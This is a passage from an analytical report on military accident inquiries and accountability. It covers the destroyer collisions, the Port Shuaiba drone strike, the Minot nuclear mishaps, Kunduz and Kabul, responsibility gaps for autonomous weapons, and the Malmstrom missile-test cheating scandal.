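The comparison needs two qualifications. First, the Navy's inquiry into one ship was never its whole explanation, because it also ran a separate Comprehensive Review of Surface Force Incidents, recognising that it needed a wider scope to find systemic causes. Second, the type of inquiry does not always determine its findings. Two months before the McCain collision, the destroyer Fitzgerald had hit a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. The officer in charge of the bridge had neither manoeuvred in time nor called the captain. The NTSB's report on that collision largely mirrored the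 Navy's and put most of the emphasis on the crew, according to Defense News' *National Transportation Safety Board faults US Navy for Fitzgerald collision*.

The Navy did not publish most of the work behind its collision reports. According to the memorandum that opens the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the Navy had completed three investigations of each collision, and the Chief of Naval Operations kept two of them under legal privilege. He released specially written reports instead. The privilege protected the government and the sailors' families in future lawsuits but, unlike a safety board's promise of confidentiality, did nothing obvious to make witnesses more candid. Even the NTSB had to redact parts of its McCain report that the Navy had designated as sensitive.

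### Port Shuaiba: an inquiry into facts

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, and killed six Army reservists. US Army Central, which oversees Army units in the Middle East, ordered an AR 15-6 investigation into the "facts and circumstances", according to CBS News' *Army review of Iran conflict's deadliest attack on U.S. soldiers*. The investigation ended in June, but the Army did not begin briefing the families until mid-November. On 2 December the Associated Press obtained a heavily redacted copy of the investigation, nearly 400 pages long. Its account appears in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

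The investigators found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. Soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. They heard an "all clear" at about 9:38, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. Planners had moved the unit to the port because intelligence suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack it, according to an ABC News story carried by the radio station KJLH. The investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths. In the public parts of their report, they recommended commendations but no discipline.

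Survivors and some of the families dispute much of this:

- **The choice of site.** Soldiers told CBS News that they had seen US intelligence before the war that put the port on an Iranian target list.
- **Fortification.** Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics for Centcom, told investigators that the bunkers were adequate and had upgraded doors. A soldier told the same investigators that the bunker he used had no doors and that the unit was still filling sandbags on the day the war began.
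- **Defence against drones.** The unit asked for more protection in the week before the attack but never received it, according to a Stars and Stripes report cited in IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*.
- **Medical care.** An official said that the port had six trained medical personnel for 165 soldiers. A complaint by Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, says that there was no doctor and only one ambulance.

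An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the investigation was meant to establish facts and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. In the version of the story carried by WSOC-TV, the official added that the Army would have reconsidered if investigators had found malfeasance.

The Army's rules partly support this explanation. Officers told the Associated Press that Hinson and another general went ahead with the plan to use the port knowing it lacked drone defences. Under AR 15-6, generally only the Army's most senior leaders and its inspector general can authorise an investigation into alleged misconduct by a general. An ordinary investigator who comes across such an allegation must pass it on.

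But an AR 15-6 investigation does not have to be this narrow. Under the regulation, investigators are to address leadership, resources and policy when these are relevant, and commanders may use the evidence for discipline. The threshold for looking further is also low, because under the 2025 directive "credible" evidence only has to raise a question that would lead a reasonable official to inquire. Sworn statements about missing defences seem to do that, at least for some of the complaints.

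The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the Army made "every effort". If investigators did not examine whether commanders had acted wrongly, the lack of findings against those commanders does not clear them. To show that the Army had done everything possible, investigators would have had to list the available defences and explain why the port did not get them. They may have done so in the more than 50 pages that the Army blanked out entirely, but families and the public cannot tell.

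Who ordered the inquiry also matters, because the two generals were following orders from US Army Central and Centcom when they used the port. Under AR 15-6, a commander with a perceived conflict of interest, such as an investigation that will examine that commander's own decisions, should pass the matter to the next superior. US Army Central could reply that this investigation was not examining its decisions, but that would confirm the critics' complaint about scope. Ramsbottom has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

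The commanders may still have been right to use the port. They were spreading out troops whom Iran might attack, and most of the missiles and drones Iran fired did not get through. A larger base might have lost more people. An inquiry into the decision would have compared the port with the alternatives the commanders had in February.

### Hindsight bias

Whoever appoints such an inquiry, its members would already know where the drone landed. This would expose them to **hindsight bias**, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, giving different groups different endings. Those told an ending generally rated it as more likely than those who were not told it, even when he asked them to answer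 as if they did not know it.

A warning can look more useful after an attack than it was beforehand. If commanders had moved troops to 20 sites and received a warning about every one, an inquiry into a drone strike on one site would find a warning about exactly that site, and it would look decisive. But the warning would not have helped commanders decide which site to protect first. In the Port Shuaiba case, the alleged target list is therefore more important than general complaints about thin walls, provided that it singled out the port rather than including nearly every American position in Kuwait.

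Hindsight bias can affect independent reviewers as much as commanders. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod fire an accident waiting to happen, but people can say that about almost any accident afterwards. The hazards that BAE Systems left open are better evidence, because they were on record as unresolved before the aircraft was lost. Haddon-Cave's test for naming people also helped limit the bias, because it was based on what was reasonable at the time.

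Written records from before an accident are usually the best protection against hindsight bias. Investigators can also give experts the case file with the outcome removed and ask what they would have done. This is hard to do after a famous disaster, but it could work for a technical decision that the press has not covered.

Leaders can also misuse the idea of hindsight bias. A commander who ignored a specific, well-founded warning may dismiss all criticism as hindsight. That defense fails if other people saw the same evidence beforehand and acted on it. On the Gettysburg, for example, the identification system kept breaking down before the crew fired, so commanders' failure to deal with it can't be excused as something visible only in hindsight.

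### Schlesinger's task force and nuclear advocacy

An inquiry can also go wrong when its members already favour a remedy. In *The Minot Investigations*, Hans Kristensen accused Schlesinger's task force of moving from fixing safety problems to promoting nuclear weapons. Kristensen studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long supported arms control.

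He objected mainly to the second report, from December 2008. It proposed replacing the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile or extending its life. It also proposed formal requirements for modernising or replacing nuclear-capable fighter aircraft and air-launched missiles. When US European Command suggested that weapons based outside Europe could deter an attack just as credibly and at lower cost, the task force dismissed this view as narrow.

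Kristensen traced the problem to Defense Secretary Gates's instructions. In June 2008 Gates had asked the task force to examine the control of nuclear weapons and to strengthen international understanding of the "continued role and credibility" of the US deterrent. Gates had therefore invited some advocacy, which weakens the charge that the task force exceeded its remit. But his instructions support the broader complaint, because they required the same people to find out what was wrong with the nuclear forces and to reassure the world about them.

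The two sides also explained the decline differently. The task force thought leaders had neglected a mission that remained essential, while Kristensen thought the lack of attention was a symptom of nuclear weapons becoming less central to American security. The task force's view leads to more senior posts and new weapons, and his leads to giving up missions that no longer justify the effort of handling weapons safely. The Minot evidence cannot settle this, because a missed flashlight check is equally dangerous whether the country needs many cruise missiles or few. A new Tomahawk would not have prevented the flight, but a command with daily responsibility for the bombers might have.

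Earlier in 2008, an Air Force review had found that nuclear storage sites in Europe would need considerable extra resources to meet the Pentagon's security standards. Kristensen objects that the task force then concluded that everything there was fine, while arguing that the weapons should stay. If he is right, its members' support for the deployment may have made them less alert to the kind of weakness Gates had asked them to find.

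## Who is punished, and on what grounds

After an inquiry reports, a commander, minister or prosecutor decides whether to act against anyone. The mildest steps in the US forces are letters of counselling, admonishment and reprimand, in rising order of severity. Even a letter can end a career by blocking promotion. Harsher steps include removal from command, dismissal from the service, and trial, which can lead to prison.

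| Case | Highest rank affected | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | None | No sanctions |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Lieutenant colonel, among those charged | Charges dropped; one captain tried and acquitted |
| Minot, 2007 | Colonel | Removal |
| Taiwan shipment, June 2008 | Air Force secretary and chief of staff | Removal, through resignation |
| Taiwan shipment, September 2008 | Lieutenant general | Reprimand; removal of three colonels |
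| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | General, reportedly two-star | General's sanction not published; one officer removed, others reprimanded |
| Destroyer collisions, 2017 | Vice admiral | Removal; trial of the McCain's captain |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | None | No sanctions |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Group captain (equal to a colonel) | Dismissal without trial |
| Pocheon bombing, 2025 | Colonel | Removal; criminal investigation |

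These cases are prominent and unusually well documented, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people are punished in general. The number of mishandled weapons that went unnoticed is unknown, and armed forces seldom disclose private reprimands.

### Minot's airmen and the Air Force's leaders

The Air Force removed three colonels over the Minot flight: the wing commander and maintenance group commander at Minot, and the operations group commander at Barksdale. *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* (Baker, 2007) reports that both Minot colonels had taken command only that June, so they were punished partly for habits that had developed under their predecessors. The Air Force announced four other disciplinary actions, all against personnel ranked lieutenant colonel or below, but the Associated Press reported that it would punish 70 airmen. Randolph's official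 account, *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*, does not include that total.

After the Taiwan shipment, Defense Secretary Gates held much more senior people responsible. On 5 June 2008 he accepted the resignations of Michael Wynne, the Air Force secretary, and General Michael Moseley, the chief of staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case* found nothing comparable in modern US military history. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates* (2008), Gates said that reprimands and removals lower down would not adequately address the broader problem. He said the Air Force's leaders had lost focus on their most sensitive mission, let standards fall, and paid more attention only after two incidents. Asked whether his other disagreements with the Air Force had played a part, Gates replied that he had relied entirely on Admiral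 Donald's report.

The new leaders disciplined six generals and nine colonels that September. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*, the lieutenant general in charge of logistics received a reprimand, the harshest letter given to any of the generals. The major generals commanding the missile force and the logistics centre in Utah received admonishments but kept their posts. The Army disciplined two more generals. CBS News described them as brigadiers, while the Associated Press' *Air Force, Army officers punished for nuclear lapse* (2008) described them as two-star generals.

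At the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Acting Secretary Donley and Gen. Schwartz* (2008), a reporter asked why these officers had not lost their jobs, as Moseley had. General Norton Schwartz, Moseley's successor, insisted that he had held them to the same standard. He and Michael Donley, the acting secretary, also said they had kept some officers because the Air Force needed their expertise. That was sensible for a force short of nuclear experience, but it meant that penalties depended partly on how hard the officers were to replace.

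Another reporter pointed out that the Minot punishments had fallen mostly on junior people. Donley answered that he had worked from the units named in Donald's report. The scope of each inquiry therefore helped determine who was punished. Raaberg had investigated one flight involving two bases, while Donald had asked who was supposed to be supervising the missile force. Schlesinger's panel later found serious inattention in the defense secretary's office. *Schlesinger's Second Bite* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that Gates disciplined nobody in response. The magazine belongs to an association that champions the Air Force, but it was right that the Air Force and the secretary's office were treated differently.

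### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, and believed they were hitting an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. The charity had repeatedly given US officials the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2016).

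The US commander in Afghanistan brought in three generals from outside the country to investigate. They interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human error, made worse by fatigue and by process and equipment failures, according to CENTCOM (2016). The commander concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary action, including a general who, according to unnamed officials, held two-star rank.

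The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer lost his command, seven people received reprimands, six went to counselling and two to retraining. Eckel's *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* (2016) reports that nobody faced a court-martial and that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry.

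Centcom said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. The law is less settled than this suggests. In the Galić case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An honest mistake is not recklessness, so whether the Kunduz attack was a war crime depends on whether anyone involved saw a serious risk and carried on.

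No one was reprimanded for the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which came days after a bombing had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. The strike hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Central Command initially announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat from the Afghan branch of Islamic State. General Frank McKenzie, who headed the command, acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

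The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found a series of errors but no criminal negligence. One error was that the strike team missed a child in the area shortly before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed "confirmation bias", the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes, according to Babb's *US Military Will Not Punish Personnel Over Deadly Errant Strike in Kabul* (2021).

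Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command to review the findings. Neither recommended discipline, and Austin agreed, according to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021). McKenzie was a poor choice of reviewer because his command had initially called the strike a success. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the outcome as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian harm.

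The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that the strike resulted from a breakdown in process and was "not the result of poor leadership", as quoted in the magazine Coffee or Die. These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone designs a targeting process, trains people to use it and decides when it is good enough. If the process failed, the next step would have been to ask what the people responsible for it did.

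Sixteen people faced action over Kunduz, where investigators found broken rules, and nobody did over Kabul, where they found none. The number of dead does not explain the different treatment. Punishing people only for breaking rules protects those who make honest mistakes under pressure, but it gives senior officers little reason to worry about a bad procedure that everyone follows.

### Four ways to hold an officer to account

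**Dereliction of duty** is a crime under US military law. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to do it, deliberately or through neglect. This would be hard to prove against someone like Minot's controller, who testified that nobody had trained him to check the database.

Dereliction charges have had mixed results in these cases. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force charged one of the fighter pilots, a lieutenant colonel, with dereliction and negligent homicide, but later dropped the case. A court-martial acquitted the captain who had supervised the AWACS controllers. The Air Force chief of staff then administratively barred five officers, including both pilots, from flying duties for at least three years. The captain of the John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction in 2018 and received a reprimand and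 a fine.

**Loss of confidence** allows a superior to remove an officer they no longer trust with a command, even if the officer has committed no offence. Removal can therefore be quick. The Navy removed the vice admiral in charge of its Seventh Fleet two days after the McCain collision, long before investigators had finished. Speed matters if the same officer might let another accident happen, but the public may take the removal as a finding of guilt.

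US Navy Regulations call a **captain's responsibility** for a ship "absolute", with narrow exceptions, and a captain who delegates a task remains responsible for it. The Fitzgerald's captain was in his cabin when his ship collided with a freighter, and his watch officer had not called him. The Navy removed him from command and charged him with negligent homicide, but later dropped all the charges and issued a letter of censure. By then, a military judge had found that the Navy's leaders had unlawfully influenced the case through their public comments. The regulation can justify removing a captain from command, but prosecutors still have to prove what the captain did wrong.

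In South Korea, two air force unit commanders were booked for **negligent supervision** over an accidental bombing at Pocheon. On 6 March 2025, two KF-16 fighters dropped eight bombs outside a training range because the pilots had entered the wrong coordinates. The bombs injured 52 people by the city's count (The Korea Times, *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing*, 2025). The air force found that three chances to correct the error were missed, and its chief of staff publicly took responsibility (The Korea Times, *3 missed opportunities to fix error resulted in KF-16s' accidental airstrike*, 2025).

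Five days after the accidental bombing, the South Korean Air Force removed a colonel and a lieutenant colonel from command for dereliction and poor supervision (Bernama's *South Korean Air Force Dismisses Two Unit Commanders Over Accidental Jet Bombing* (2025)). It also suspended the pilots' flying qualifications for a year (Asia Business Daily's *KF-16 Friendly Fire Incident Pilots Suspended from Air Duty for 1 Year*). Investigators later treated both commanders as criminal suspects alongside the pilots. They argued that the commanders had a duty to check the mission plan and had helped cause the bombing by failing to do so, Asia Business Daily reported. This test is more demanding than holding commanders responsible simply because they led the unit, since investigators must identify a specific check that each commander omitted.

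India's government dismissed three officers over the BrahMos missile launch, including the unit's commanding officer, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022). It did so without a court-martial, where it would have had to prove its case. The government later told the Delhi High Court that a court-martial would have been "inexpedient", partly because the case was sensitive, Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reported.

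One of the three, an engineering officer, is challenging his dismissal under the Air Force Act, according to LiveLaw's *Brahmos Missile Misfire*. The government's lawyer replied that the officer could not contest it in those proceedings (NDTV's *On Challenge To Officer's Dismissal Over Brahmos Misfire, Court Seeks Centre's Stand*). Although secrecy about a missile system is a legitimate concern, without a trial the officers could not test the evidence against them or the air force's explanation of the launch.

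### Command responsibility for war crimes

International law can hold commanders criminally responsible for crimes they neither ordered nor committed. The modern doctrine owes much to the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Critics objected that the prosecution never showed he had known about the atrocities. Later treaties spelled out what a commander must know to be held responsible.

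Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime covered by the treaty, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, to stop it or to have it investigated.

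Under the "should have known" standard, a commander cannot escape blame by avoiding bad news. But the first condition excludes most of the failures discussed here. If the Kunduz crew honestly believed they were firing on insurgents, they committed no war crime, so their commander cannot be held responsible for one. The doctrine was made for commanders who tolerate atrocities, and it gives courts little basis for punishing a commander whose badly run headquarters causes an innocent mistake.

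A prosecution can also fail on the third condition. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had misjudged which measures he could reasonably have taken from another country.

### Strict accountability and just culture

The best-known defence of the naval rule is a Wall Street Journal editorial from 1952, written after the destroyer Hobson collided with an aircraft carrier and 176 sailors died. It argued that people will not long trust leaders who do not have to answer for what they do. A more practical argument is that outsiders can rarely establish what a captain knew, so accepting ignorance as an excuse would give captains less reason to find out how their crews really work.

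Supporters of **just culture** would punish people for how they behaved rather than for how badly things turned out. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a common version in 2001. He would console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who took a risk without recognizing it, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk.

At Minot, the untrained controller belongs in the first group and the navigator who made a spot check probably belongs in the second. A handler who said a pylon was "good to go" knowing nobody had looked at it would belong in the third, but the evidence does not show that anyone did this. India's combat crew would come closest to recklessness if, as the air force says, they knew the missile's connectors were attached.

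The psychologist James Reason recommended separating these groups with a substitution test, which means asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing. Practical drift makes this test awkward to apply. Spot checks had become normal in the navigator's squadron, so a colleague would probably have done what he did. The test would then excuse everyone in the squadron, and it would be more useful to ask who let the shortcut become normal.

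Sidney Dekker, who writes on accidents and has flown airliners, adds that someone has to decide where error ends and recklessness begins. That person usually knows the outcome and may have an interest in the decision. McKenzie's part in the Kabul review is a good example.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if removal and punishment serve different purposes. Command of a ship or a bomber wing is a position of trust, and a service can reasonably take it away without proving personal fault, though it should have to prove fault to send someone to prison. Strict accountability is harsh on officers like Minot's new wing commander, but the alternative is to keep commanders whose crews and superiors no longer trust them.

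### Does punishment make people careful or quiet?

The threat of punishment cannot prevent an unintended slip, but it might discourage someone from deliberately skipping a check. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the penalty. His evidence comes from ordinary crime, but if it also applies to military crews, punishing people only after accidents is a weak deterrent. Suppose that crews skip a check 1,000 times and that one omission leads to an accident. The service would then punish only that omission, whereas inspectors who secretly watched one in every 50 occasions when the check was due would catch about 20.

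The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is stronger, though it comes mostly from civilian work. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who filed them from penalties. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units found that the better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. The hospital sample is small, and neither study shows that more reports led to fewer accidents. But both suggest that reported errors could fall in a service that punishes harshly, even if its practice was getting worse.

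Punishing one mistake can also push people into the opposite one. After Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987, the Navy removed its captain and reprimanded him for failing to defend the ship. A year later, the captain of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, and kept his command. The defense secretary rejected a proposed letter of censure for one of the ship's officers, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command. Nothing shows that the Stark reprimand influenced the decision to fire. But a captain who compared the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that hesitating to fire was the greater danger to his career.

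Russian investigators open a criminal case whenever a Ukrainian attack succeeds, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Two Russian military commanders jailed for negligence over Ukrainian missile strike* (2023). A Moscow court gave two air-defence officers four years in prison after a closed trial, the first conviction for "failure to repel an attack". The threat of prison for missing a missile gives officers a strong reason to fire at anything they are unsure about.

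### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a fully autonomous weapon could commit what would otherwise be a war crime and leave nobody to blame fairly. He considered three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned users that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and they cannot foresee everything a learning system will do.
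- **The commander.** If the machine really chooses its own targets, its choices are not the commander's.
- **The machine.** Punishing it would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Philosophers call the problem a **responsibility gap**, a term that Andreas Matthias had applied to learning machines in 2004.

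The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk of using a weapon whose behaviour nobody could fully predict. This is convincing morally, since we blame people for other reckless gambles, but less so in criminal law, where taking a risk is often a lesser offence than intending the result, or no offence at all. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared autonomous weapons to bridges. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be and blames engineers or regulators if it falls short. On their view, if a weapon meets a reasonable standard and still kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to blame.

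States can also answer for what their forces do. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability. After Kunduz, it made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. If accountability means compensating victims and fixing the cause, a state can provide it without finding any individual guilty. But the state has to acknowledge that it fired, and the US government has not publicly done so over Minab.

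Minab doesn't fit Sparrow's argument very well, because people approved the targets. Responsibility is instead spread thinly among intelligence staff, Centcom's Maven users, Palantir and Hegseth, and each can blame somebody else. The same could happen with a paper target list. The Pentagon had announced no sanctions by mid-October 2026, when The Straits Times reported on the delayed investigation.

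In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and those who built it.

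The McCain collision supports her. The captain and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty at courts-martial in May 2018, but the NTSB's report, which named the steering system's backup manual mode as a contributing factor, did not come out until 2019. In a similar civilian case, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but its safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, so an operator who is blamed for a system's failure may still be partly at fault.

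The other cases support Elish's claim less. After Vincennes and Kabul, nobody directly involved in firing lost a job, and at Pocheon the commanders became suspects along with the pilots. Nobody has counted enough cases to show how common her pattern is. At Minab, the people most exposed to punishment would be the users who, according to CNN's sources, ignored alerts about old intelligence. Whether it would be fair to punish them depends on how many alerts they saw each day and how long their commanders gave them to check each one.

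## Whether reforms last

To last, a reform has to survive changes of leadership, tighter budgets and fading public interest. After the Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment, the US Air Force rebuilt much of its system for managing nuclear weapons. Some of the changes have lasted well over a decade, while others went so far that they created new dangers.

### One command and harder inspections

In October 2008 the Air Force announced a new headquarters, Global Strike Command, to run its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A provisional version opened in January 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Management Change Recommended*. The nuclear forces now had a senior leader with no larger mission, which Schlesinger's panel had said they lacked. The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found that 8th Air Force again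 had daily responsibility for its B-52s. However, crews noticed that the new command was led by a three-star general, while nearly every other major command had a four-star. The Pentagon raised the post to four stars in 2015.

The rules on storage, placards and custody that the Air Force tightened in 2008 have also lasted, at least on paper. The 2024 bomber rules still require crews to be able to tell live missiles from dummies.

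The Board judged in 2011 that the risk of another unauthorised transfer was "near zero" and would stay there as long as leaders paid attention, but it did not explain how it had estimated this. Three years without a repeat would be weak evidence because, according to Senator Levin, nothing on that scale had happened in the decades before 2007 either.

Inspections became much harder. In late 2008 about 90 inspectors went to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana with orders to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Malmstrom failed, and Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming failed soon afterwards. Air Combat Command's units had passed every surety inspection for two years, so some failures were probably a good sign.

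### Too many inspectors

By 2010 the inspections had become a burden. Minot, which has a bomber wing and a missile wing, had only 65 days in 2009, including weekends and holidays, without an inspection, a major exercise, an official visit or some other special effort. A year has at least 104 weekend days, so at least 39 of them must have been taken up by these events.

In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors commonly examined a weapons support squadron of fewer than 150 people. Eight or ten inspectors might watch two technicians do one job. At least one unit failed because distracted inspectors had not seen a technician perform a step and would not take the team's word for it. The Board also found that 48% of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance now worked at headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them. The reform had taken experienced supervisors away from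 the storage areas it was supposed to improve.

Two years later, the Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) describes the trucks in which crews in Europe maintained B61 nuclear bombs. Each truck had a hoist bolted to its walls. The technical manual required two threads of each bolt to stick out beyond the nut, but these bolts ended level with it. Although crews had used the hoists for 22 years without trouble, the Air Force's European command banned them. Crews then had to bring bombs in with a forklift and move the 200-pound tail sections by hand.

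The Board thought this was far more dangerous than the short bolts. Twenty-two years without a failure doesn't prove that the hoist was safe, but the sensible comparison was with a forklift, which few people would prefer for moving a nuclear bomb. The Air Force had fixed the problem by the time the report came out.

Other precautions also did more harm than good. At one missile base, technicians stopped work 55 times between May and August 2010 because they found nicks or scratches that their manual did not cover. Engineers later decided that 52 of the items were serviceable. Each stoppage delayed a crew by about a day and meant extra handling of warhead components. Personnel screening had also become stricter. An airman who saw an off-base dentist for a routine filling could be off nuclear duty for several days, and colleagues worked longer shifts to cover.

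People at headquarters had little reason to stop adding checks. If something went wrong, they could point to the new check, while the crews who had to carry it out lost time and grew more tired. Sergeants and junior officers told the Board that their leaders either did not trust them or were protecting their own careers.

The Board relied heavily on such conversations, which leaves a gap in its case. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, pointed out that the 2011 report does not show in detail how the units' proficiency changed as inspections increased. The Board shows convincingly that the extra inspections were expensive and sometimes absurd, but not how many the Air Force could safely have dropped.

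### Cheating at Malmstrom

The Board's 2013 report called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed". That June an Air Force general said missile crews' morale was "exceedingly good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Phone records later suggested that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing test answers since November 2011.

These officers spend 24 hours at a time on alert in underground launch centres. They also took monthly proficiency tests. According to PBS, the compromised tests covered emergency war orders, the messages that direct the targeting and launch of missiles. The pass mark was 90%, but at the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Air Force Secretary Deborah James said that commanders had in some cases promoted officers on scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100% every time. Lieutenant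 General Stephen Wilson, who headed Global Strike Command, said that none of them had needed to cheat to pass.

Even a very good officer cannot honestly get full marks every month. Suppose that a test has 30 questions and that an officer answers each correctly 98% of the time. The chance of a perfect score on one test is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Under these assumptions, the chance of twelve perfect scores in a row is about 1 in 1,400, so a squadron full of officers with perfect records should have made a commander suspicious.

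The wing was also under pressure from inspectors. In August 2013 it failed a surety inspection. Its commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, would not discuss the details, according to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *341st Missile Wing commander issues statement on NSI results* (2013). An internal review later obtained by the Associated Press showed that the wing failed because security forces were too slow to recapture a silo in a simulated attack, according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). When inspectors returned in October, the wing achieved what Stanley called "a perfect score", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The cheating may have continued into November.

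The testing system did not expose it. Investigators found test material on the phones of missile officers while looking into suspected drug offences. An inquiry led by Lieutenant General Mike Holmes confirmed misconduct by 79 officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
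| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |

Four officers were at the centre of the ring. The number under investigation reached 100 because more cases came in after Holmes had finished. The Air Force cleared nine officers, and its criminal investigators kept nine other cases, eight of which involved mishandled classified information. One text message included a photograph of a classified answer.

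Stanley resigned on 27 March 2014. The Air Force removed nine officers below him: the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, four squadron commanders, two squadron operations directors and the officer in charge of standards and evaluation. None had taken part in the cheating, but Holmes reported that leaders had demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" some rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. He also found fault far above the wing, yet nobody outside it was punished, as Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* pointed out.

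Wilson said that the inquiry had found no cheating at the other two missile bases. When a reporter asked whether investigators had asked people there directly, Wilson replied that they had questioned focus groups, and that he had asked every crew member to report anything that might disqualify them from nuclear duty. Few people would volunteer information that could end their careers. The same pressure for perfect scores existed across the missile force, so the lack of evidence from the other bases is only mildly reassuring.

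### What the two 2014 reviews concluded

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in early 2014. Madelyn Creedon, then an assistant secretary of defense, led the internal review with a rear admiral and a senior enlisted leader, according to her Senate testimony (Creedon 2015). Retired General Larry Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey led the 90-day external review, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

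Welch was an awkward choice in one respect, because he had praised the force's recovery a year earlier. He had also chaired the Board's inquiries of 2008, 2011 and 2013, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force’s nuclear unit*. The new report was nevertheless much harsher.

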